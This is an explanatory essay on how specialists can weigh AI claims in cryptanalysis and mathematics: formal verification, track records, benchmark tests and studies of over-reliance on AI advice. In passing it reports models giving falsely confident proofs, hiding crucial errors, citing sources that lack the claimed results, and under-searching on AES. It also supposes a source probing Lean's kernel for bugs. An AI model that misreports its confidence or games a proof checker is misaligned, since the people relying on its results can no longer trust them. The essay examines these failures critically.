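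The original proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. In 2013 researchers removed that assumption for one type of processor by checking the compiled program itself. The secrecy proofs do not cover information leaked through timing. That gap became more important in 2018, when researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws that leak data this way.

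A web browser that runs on seL4 can still have flaws, though a correctly configured kernel can limit the damage. A specialist who hears that a system is "formally verified" should therefore ask which parts the proof covers, what property it establishes, and whether it applies to the version and processor she will use. The original verification of seL4 took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. AI may greatly reduce the work such proofs require, but someone will still have to read the specification, as a mathematician has to read a formal statement.

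### Why failed attacks build trust in ciphers

Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use resist every practical attack. For public-key encryption, such a general proof would also settle P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. Cryptographers instead publish their designs, invite others to break them, and become more confident in a design as capable people try and fail.

Researchers also attack weakened versions of a cipher to measure how much protection remains. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data, scrambles its input in at least ten rounds. It has been a standard for 25 years, yet the attacks that researchers study most closely still break only versions with up to seven rounds, and the seven-round attacks are impractical to carry out. If attacks moved steadily from five rounds to nine, confidence in AES would fall even though the full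 cipher remained unbroken.

SIKE is a recent example of how this kind of trust can fail. It was a method for exchanging secret keys that was meant to withstand even quantum computers. The idea behind it dated from 2011, and in July 2022 SIKE advanced to the fourth round of a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered the secret key of its smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. Others could confirm the break by running their code.

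The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, before the idea behind SIKE existed, but the people who had examined the method had not connected the two. Eleven years of failed attacks were correlated checks, because most of the attackers had similar training and missed the same idea. There was also a warning in 2017, when Christophe Petit showed that extra information published by methods of this kind made some variants easier to break. An attack that nearly works should lower confidence in a design.

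### How specialists confirmed AI attacks in 2026

The year's clearest AI result in cryptography was an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let people confirm who sent a message. HAWK had reached the third round of another NIST contest. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the scheme after about 60 hours of work and roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

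Anthropic ran the full attack on that small version. It could not do the same for larger keys, so the claim about them depends on a proof by Straznickas and Weis in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. HAWK's designers received the attack in June, helped verify it, and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement. Earlier that day, The Hacker News (2026) had looked for an independent reproduction and found none. But the designers were qualified to find a mistake and had a strong motive to look for one.

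Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) adds that a person reached similar results later that week. HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas recalls three or four earlier attacks that had come very close, and these were a warning, as with SIKE.

A month earlier, four human researchers had proposed an even stronger attack on HAWK that depended on four untested assumptions. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to build and test much of it in about two days. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a very small size and in none of 51 at twice that size. The 51 failures are weak evidence by themselves, because even with an unchanged success rate there was a 70 per cent chance that all of them would fail. A quantity related to the number of trials needed gave better evidence. The proposal implied that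 doubling the size would multiply the trials by about eight, but this quantity rose about 360-fold. Saarinen traced the problem to one of the four assumptions, which the researchers later accepted was invalid.

An attack that people can run is much easier to confirm than one they can't, as two other results from Anthropic show. Claude developed an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The researchers checked the attack by confirming that it recovered a key they had chosen at random. Claude also made the best attack of its type on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack needs 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can run it. Claude found the improvement in about a week, and two researchers who were not cryptographers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

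Saarinen's own AI-assisted work on the McEliece encryption system also produced results that were easy to confirm. He recovered the secret keys for several public challenges and verified them with the organisers' scripts. The challenges used unusually weak settings, so recovering their keys does not show that the standard version is insecure.

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of NIST's main standards for resisting quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one describes a new quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems. The attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. According to Xinhua's *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), a new review group of 21 cryptographers found that the attack was far from breaking the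 standards.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI made a more serious claim, that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the weakness affects elliptic-curve cryptography, which many websites and messaging apps use. Anthropic had reportedly known since at least October, and OpenAI had replicated the finding in November. Agreement between competitors is better evidence than a second run by the same company. If the attack is practical, the companies can also prove it without publishing the method. Outsiders could generate a new key and ask the companies for its secret half, and anyone could then check the answer.

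### What a failed attack by AI adds

Bayes' rule also shows how much more confident a specialist should be in a cipher after an AI fails to break it. Suppose the specialist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the cipher has a practical flaw. If the AI would find 80 per cent of such flaws, its failure to find one lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If it would find only 10 per cent of them, the chance falls to about 9 per cent.

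Experts can reasonably hope that AI will catch some of what they miss. Saarinen notes that the models have extremely broad knowledge of mathematics and cryptography, so they might connect a cipher with an obscure theorem, as Castryck and Decru did with SIKE. But several runs of one model may all overlook the same idea, and the next model may find it.

A failure may also mean that the AI barely tried. In Anthropic's first runs on AES, Claude reported that "there's nothing easy to find" because experts had studied the cipher so thoroughly. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it improved the seven-round attack. The first runs were therefore weak evidence that AES is secure, because they reflected Claude's effort more than the cipher's strength.

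In a similar case from ordinary software, Mythos found only one vulnerability in curl in May, and SecurityWeek considered whether this reflected curl's security or the model's limits. By 12 June the project had 18 vulnerabilities waiting to be announced, and by November its total for the year had reached 81. The single finding in May was therefore poor evidence that curl had few flaws left.

Specialists can estimate how often an AI would find a weakness by testing it on ciphers whose weaknesses are already known. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark in which models attack historical ciphers and practical attacks can be checked automatically. A model may have read how old ciphers were broken, so the best test cases are new ciphers with planted weaknesses.

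Specialists also need to know about failed attempts, because companies mostly announce successes. The 21 cryptographers have asked AI laboratories to disclose which attacks they tried, which systems resisted, and how much computing power and research effort they spent on each. If a company reported a month of failed attacks on a cipher by an AI that had found 45 of 50 planted weaknesses under similar conditions, that would be much stronger evidence of the cipher's security than an unexplained statement that it had survived.

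## Judging the source by its record and its interests

People often have to form a view of an AI result before anyone has checked it, or without the training to follow the check. They can still examine its source. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- the arguments each expert gives
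- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence on this list. He was writing about people, and several of the items are weaker evidence when the source is an AI model.

### Arguments, agreement and credentials

A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, but can watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, Goldman counts that as some evidence that the first knows more. He gives little weight to quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

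A language model can answer almost any objection in seconds, in confident prose, whether or not it is right. If 95 per cent of both its correct and its wrong proofs read well, good writing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence that a proof is correct.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 30 mathematicians refereed AI-written solutions to ten research problems. The referees often found that a solution covered routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest ones, sometimes with a remark that they followed from "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. One relied on a lemma that seemed to appear in none of its cited sources, and the referees found a counterexample to that lemma.

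A reader who can't follow a proof can therefore learn something by looking up the theorems it cites. A bad citation is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the mathematics is wrong. In the same test, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro credited one result to the wrong author in a solution that the referees passed.

Agreement from other experts counts only if it is at least partly independent. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that Y's agreement should raise a novice's confidence by this likelihood ratio:

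(chance that Y agrees with X when X is right) / (chance that Y agrees with X when X is wrong)

A guru's blind followers agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is 1, and even a thousand of them add no evidence for what he says. A second AI model likewise adds no evidence if it accepts the first model's wrong proofs as often as its correct ones.

Systems built on the same model are especially likely to agree for bad reasons. Three of the four systems in the June test relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Two of these, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro itself and a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, gave similar solutions to a problem in computability theory, and the referees criticised both for leaving out the same earlier papers.

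Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a benchmark score, but a high score on one kind of problem may be weak evidence of how well the AI will do on another. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, scored about 92 per cent on IMO-ProofBench, a benchmark of olympiad-style proofs, according to InfoQ (2026). Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that it solved six of ten research problems.

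### What a track record has to include

Goldman uses the example of an eclipse to explain how a novice can assess an expert's record. Only an expert can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see whether the expert was right. Someone who keeps making correct predictions of this kind must know something that other people don't.

Some AI claims can be settled by observing the outcome, such as a claim that a certain input will crash a program. There is no comparable event that settles whether a theorem has been proved, so an AI's record in mathematics depends on who graded its proofs and how. A reader should find out five things about that record.

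Knowing how many problems a system attempted helps experts judge its record, because solving nine out of ten would suggest a very different system from solving nine out of several hundred. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent working in Lean resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5 per cent) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (9 per cent).

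A source's record depends on what counts as a success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems in its October 2026 release, and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. Counting all 372 as solved would apply a looser standard than the company did.

Who judged a result matters because a company's own staff, referees it chose and referees chosen by someone else may all be competent but have different reasons to be strict.

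*Which version was it?* A record may belong to an older model, or to a model with extra software around it.

A system's record is a better guide when the old tasks resemble the new one. The systems in the June test tended to do best when a problem resembled something in the literature. Three of the four solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question. None made substantial progress on another geometry problem, so an average over all ten problems would be a poor guide to performance on either one.

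The length of a proof also matters. Suppose a system proves short lemmas correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a long proof depends on ten of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 35 per cent.

### First Proof

First Proof, a set of ten research questions that OpenAI's model attempted in February 2026, was the first in a series of tests that give AI systems a record of this kind. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that they had already answered each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later, so contestants could not look them up and the organisers could not quietly change them.

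Keeping the answers secret was difficult. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that a nearly identical proof of the ninth problem already existed, and that a sketch of the first proof had survived in an archived copy of its author's website. The organisers had also tried the questions on commercial models, whose owners kept the conversations for several days or weeks. For the June test, they used services that promised to keep no data.

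The February round had no formal grading, and the organisers did not check how much people had helped the AI. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems had picked the best of several attempts. The model was also still in training, and could solve two of the problems at first and others later. The company's five probable successes therefore came from a team working with several versions of a model, and do not show what any one version could do alone.

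The organisers ran the later rounds themselves. In June each system had 24 hours and no human help, and at least two referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. A solution with an error could pass only if the referees were so sure a specialist could fix it that they would not need to see the correction. A correct solution could not fail for bad writing or missing citations. The June scores below come from Howlett (2026), *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, and the October scores from First Proof (2026).

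| Round | System | Solved out of 10 | Who ran the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Best public models | 2 | Organisers |
| February | OpenAI's internal model | 5 | OpenAI |
| February | Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed | Google DeepMind |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 4 or 5 | Organisers |
| June | ProofCouncil | 6 or 7 | Organisers |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | Organisers |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 | Organisers |
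| October | Humanize | 0 | Organisers |

ProofCouncil, from a team of academics, lets models from several companies work on the same problem. In June, with GPT-5.5 Pro as its main model, it did better than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. This may be because models from different companies catch some of each other's mistakes. It also cost about $3,200 to run, compared with $117 for ChatGPT alone, so the extra computing may explain the difference. Humanize used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download.

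In February, OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved eight problems between them, with only three in common. Their models therefore had somewhat different strengths, which is a reason to give agreement between them more weight than agreement between two copies of one model.

Ten problems are still a small sample. A system that could solve only 61 per cent of such problems would have about a one in 20 chance of getting at least nine right. The October problems also had known solutions of at most 12 pages, so a score of 9 out of 10 is good evidence about a short lemma but much weaker evidence about a 150-page proof of a famous conjecture.

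### Does a model know when it is wrong?

A specialist would need much less of this evidence if a model could reliably estimate how likely its own answer was to be right. The February test suggests that the public models of the time could not. When the organisers tried them on the ten problems, the models produced confident proofs of all ten, two of which were correct. Someone who had given each proof a 95 per cent chance of being correct would have had a Brier score of 0.72, far worse than the 0.25 for answering "50 per cent" every time.

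OpenAI's researchers did better at judging their model's work, since they withdrew only one of the six solutions they had claimed. But they had also heard from outside experts.

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models showing false confidence by citing a known result as though it were stronger than it was, or by burying a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that students make errors too, but "they're definitely not trying to make errors".

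Some of this confidence may come from the instructions. In June, the prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". A model that follows this instruction cannot report failure. Another system, Princeton's Momus, described its solution to one problem as only partial.

The October round gave negative scores for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank rather than guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. Without a penalty, a system should always answer, even when it is likely to be wrong.

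These tests graded proofs, not stated probabilities, so they can't show whether a model's answers are right nine times in ten when it gives them a 90 per cent probability. A specialist can find out by asking for a probability with each answer and keeping the kind of record described earlier, separately for each version of the model.

An expert should also score hard questions separately. Suppose a model says it is 90 per cent confident in each of 1,000 answers, and it gets 855 of 900 easy questions right but only 45 of 100 hard ones. It looks perfectly calibrated because it is right 90 per cent of the time overall, but it is wrong on more than half of the hard questions, where the expert most needs help.

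### The Erdős claim of 2025 and the results of August 2026

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made progress on 11 more. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them, and Bloom had not known about those papers. Weil deleted his post.

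Finding those papers was useful work, and the solutions in them may all be correct, but it was wrong to claim that the solutions were new. "Listed as open" meant only that one website had no record of a solution.

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 had a better reception. The company published Lean proofs, and a later human audit found no confirmed serious error in the main results. Scott reports in *AI Astra proved a 1999 math problem in Lean* that Bloom called the new results "big news".

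Mathematicians again objected to what the company said about earlier work. OpenAI's press release stated that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports that two of the most exciting results relied on more recent ideas:

- The proof about packing spheres in many dimensions used an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, and presented it as new. Miller accused OpenAI of research misconduct.
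- The proof that some groups are not "sofic", meaning roughly that simpler groups cannot approximate them, combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both, still called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Howlett that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper. He blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI later changed the press release, but Scott says it did not include a correction note.

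In both 2025 and 2026, the most exaggerated claims came from the company's public announcements. Sellke's wording was more careful than Weil's, and the paper on sofic groups gave more credit than the press release did. A specialist should therefore read the technical account before deciding what a company has claimed, and ask someone who knows the literature whether the result is new.

She should not hold the 2025 episode against every later model. By September 2026, AI systems had made substantial contributions to solving dozens of Erdős problems, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*. The episode still matters for how far she trusts OpenAI's claims that a result is new, because those claims depend on people at the company as well as on the model.

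### Who gains from the announcement?

AI companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and proving a famous theorem helps them attract all three. Such interests can distort a claim even when nobody lies. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to sponsor studies of their most promising drugs, which could explain some of the gap.

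A statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more weight. When OpenAI says one of its proofs is wrong, as it did in February, a reader has little reason to doubt it. The company's disclosure that its staff helped select the attempts is credible for the same reason.

A developer's interests can also affect the tests that make up its record. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues point out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a well-known mathematics benchmark, and has access to some of its problems and solutions. A high score from an OpenAI model is therefore harder to interpret than the same score from a competitor without access, although this does not show that OpenAI trained its models on the problems or solutions.

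First Proof had no outside funding for its February round, but later accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. The organisers paid none of this money to their editorial board, and required the people who wrote the June problems not to work for AI companies from March to September. They also published the referees' reports, so outsiders can check them for favouritism.

Companies often mention outside experts to reassure readers, but how reassuring this is depends on who the experts were and what the company asked them to check. OpenAI's account of its February attempts refers to "feedback from experts" but does not name them or explain what each one read. The unit distance disproof came with comments from nine named mathematicians, but not all of them had checked the proof in detail, so the comments did not amount to nine endorsements.

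The instructions to First Proof's referees are a good model. The organisers told them to give most weight to correctness, and to comment separately on novelty, exposition and credit to earlier work. A company could publish similar instructions, along with each expert's name, the version of the paper they read, the parts they checked and any payment they received. If an expert checked only whether the result was interesting, readers would know not to treat that expert's comment as evidence that the result was true.

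### When reputation should count

It is hard to decide what to examine first without considering the source's reputation. Litt estimated that AI systems solved perhaps eight of the ten February problems, but said they "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Suppose a referee has time to read 20 manuscripts. She can expect to find ten correct proofs if they all come from a source that is right half the time, but probably none if they come from one that is right 2 per cent of the time.

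If everyone chose this way, a new source could never earn a record. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, then an unknown clerk in Madras, wrote to several English mathematicians about his discoveries and got little help until G. H. Hardy took him seriously. A referee can reduce this problem by reserving a few of her 20 places for sources she doesn't know and choosing those manuscripts at random. The results will also improve her estimate of how often such sources are right.

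A source's reputation should matter much less once a strong check exists. The table shows confidence in a claim from a trusted source and from an unknown one, using invented starting figures.

| Evidence | Trusted source | Unknown source |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation alone | 50% | 1% |
| After a check with a likelihood ratio of 19 | 95% | 16% |
| After a check with a likelihood ratio of 100,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

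After the weaker check, whether a claim is probably right or probably wrong still depends on its source. After the stronger one, a reader would have good grounds to accept either claim for most purposes. Mathematicians treated the proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way in November. Anthropic's name may have encouraged people to run the code quickly, but they accepted the proof because it passed Lean and other checkers.

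Even when Lean accepts a proof, the source still matters if it may have searched for bugs in Lean's kernel. Its proofs should then also be checked with an independent kernel.

Scott argues that the August results held up, unlike the Erdős claim of 2025, because anyone could compile the Lean proofs without relying on OpenAI's reputation. That is a good reason to believe the theorems. But Lean proofs would not have made the 2025 claim hold up, because Lean cannot check whether someone has already published a solution. Readers also could not have learned from Lean that part of the sphere-packing proof came from Miller's paper. For claims about novelty and credit, readers still have to rely on people who know the literature and on the record of whoever makes the claim.

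## How specialists misjudge AI advice and what corrects them

A specialist who knows an AI system's record can still misjudge the next answer it gives. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Average accuracy can hide both. In this invented example, three reviewers judge the same 100 AI answers, of which 80 are right:

| Reviewer | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements |
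|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 62 | 18 | 2 | 18 | 80 |
| C | 71 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 80 |

Reviewer A accepts everything, so her review adds nothing. Reviewer B catches 18 of the 20 wrong answers but also rejects 18 correct ones. A firm that builds ciphers into satellites should prefer B, while a mathematician looking for lemmas to try should prefer A. A warning about AI errors might help A, but it would probably lead B to reject even more of the correct answers.

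### Matching trust to ability

People trusted automated systems too much or too little before modern AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, that drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

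Lee and See call trust well calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. Trust also needs resolution, meaning it changes when the system's ability does. A mathematician who is almost as confident in a model's 150-page proof as in its two-page lemma has poor resolution. Trust should also be specific to a function and a time. A reader might trust a model's algebra but not its citations, and should reassess that trust when the company updates the model. One developer quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that the first versions of a code-review bot made so many poor comments that people would ignore it. If they keep ignoring it after it improves, they are under-relying on it.

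People can base trust on a system's performance, on how it works, or on what its designers built it to do. Since nobody can follow how a large model reaches an answer, specialists must rely mostly on performance, and Lee and See note that trust based on only one of these can be fragile. A person's general willingness to trust is a poor predictor of how well they will supervise a machine. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high for complacency noticed more of a system's failures than the others did, 53 per cent compared with 19 per cent.

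### Security analysts and a wrong "harmless" verdict

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's AI agent for sorting suspicious emails. He recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, and each classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless. A control group of 52 worked without AI, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the rest saw no verdicts but received the emails in an order based on them. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and attached plausible reasons to them.

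| Agent's verdict | Control analysts who reached the same verdict | Analysts who agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmless", correct | 65% | 86% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 17% | 46% |
| "Malicious", correct | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 48% | 54% |

The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The first two rows show less under-reliance on the agent for harmless emails, which manual reviewers often wrongly suspect, but many more missed threats when the agent was wrong.

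On balance, the advice helped the analysts. Each queue contained five malicious emails and, going by these percentages, both groups caught about four. But the control group raised about seven false alarms per queue, compared with three in the group that saw the verdicts.

However, their agreement with the agent became weaker evidence. When the agent calls an email harmless and a control analyst independently agrees, the analyst's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 65/17, or 3.8. For an analyst who has seen the agent's verdict, the ratio is 86/46, or 1.9. A manager who treated that analyst's agreement as an independent check would be overconfident in the result.

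Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails that the agent considers harmless, because they will probably agree with it anyway. Whether that is good advice depends on how much harm a missed threat would do. In the experiment, one in 20 "harmless" verdicts was wrong, and analysts caught 54 per cent of those errors. They would therefore catch one extra threat for every 37 of these emails they reviewed, which would take about half an hour at their average speed and which some organisations would consider worthwhile.

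### Data analysis with a hidden flaw

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) set a task much closer to research than sorting an email, which takes about a minute. They gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Everyone used the same AI agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

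The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute. Left to itself, the agent constructed one from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. For example, if it labelled everyone who attended few meetings as a leaver and then predicted leavers from meeting attendance, its predictions would be almost perfect but would provide no information about who actually leaves. This is why the reported accuracy of the agent's models was typically 90 per cent or more.

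Of the 20 participants, 15 submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. Experts more often divided the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the task. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and found the work easier, but their results were no better. Ma and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses to test, since 20 people are too few to establish them.

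In the code-review survey, 46 per cent of developers often worried that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. They suggested useful remedies for the other main problems of AI review, but none for this one. AI help can also interfere with learning to review. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices who checked software requirements with a language model found defects less accurately than those without it. Novices also learned less from the exercise if they used the model on their first attempt.

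### How often do professionals make each mistake?

Medicine has the most detailed counts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

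The average concealed both mistakes:

- In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. The physician failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of them, or 36 per cent.
- In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of them, or 35 per cent.

The rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are almost equal, but under-reliance lost more correct answers because the AI was right in most disagreements. Under-reliance was also the bigger problem in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

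Other experts were wrong more often than right when they switched to the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent. They switched in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

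A low overall rate of harm from AI advice may only mean that the AI was seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI misled pathologists into adopting a wrong diagnosis in 12 of 5,264 assessments, or 0.2 per cent. But the AI was wrong in only 120 assessments, so it misled pathologists in 10 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

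### Earlier studies of radiologists

The best-known experiment on over-reliance is a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

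| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The radiologists' initial trust was reasonable, since a system that is wrong 30 per cent of the time has only a 3 per cent chance of being right ten times in a row. But the system in effect changed after the tenth case, as an AI model can after an update, and the radiologists did not adjust enough.

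*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023) reports an apparently opposite result. Radiologists in the study gave AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions did not improve their performance on average. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although both might depend on the same shadow on an X-ray.

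The same person can give the AI too little weight in one case and count the same evidence twice in another. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these errors, hospitals should usually give each case to either a radiologist or an AI, rather than both.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, and found the same problem more widely. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions, and they tended to bring gains when people alone outperformed the AI. That is a bad sign for specialists whose AI already outperforms them, although most of those experiments used much weaker systems.

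### Recording a judgement first

A specialist who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's cannot later pretend to have agreed with it all along. She can also count how often changing her mind makes her answer better or worse. But writing down an answer first does not prevent over-reliance. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' experiment did so, and they still abandoned a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

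*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own with clinicians who saw it afterwards. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI the score was 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

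On cases that lasted about ten minutes, clinicians took 57 seconds longer when they gave their own answer first, though this difference could again be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

The trial's procedure also had a mistake. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI answered first. The clinicians were therefore getting some of their own opinions back. A specialist who wants a second opinion should withhold her answer until the AI has given its own.

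*ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes a tool for security analysts, cites research suggesting that delaying recommendations reduces over-reliance but can make experienced analysts rely on the AI too little.

### Explanations and citations

An explanation is useful if it makes right answers more convincing than wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether AI explanations do this with 125 people who had finished high school. Each person judged AI answers, half of them wrong, to eight hard science and mathematics problems. The participants could follow some of the reasoning but usually could not solve the problems, much like an expert facing a result beyond her ability. The rates below are calculated from the published scores.

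| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People shown the full reasoning had the same overall accuracy, 60 per cent, but accepted more wrong answers. With only 25 people in each group, these differences are uncertain.

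In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working without AI. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not clearly improve accuracy. When the top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it 80 per cent of the time if it headed a list, but only 30 per cent if it came with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses.

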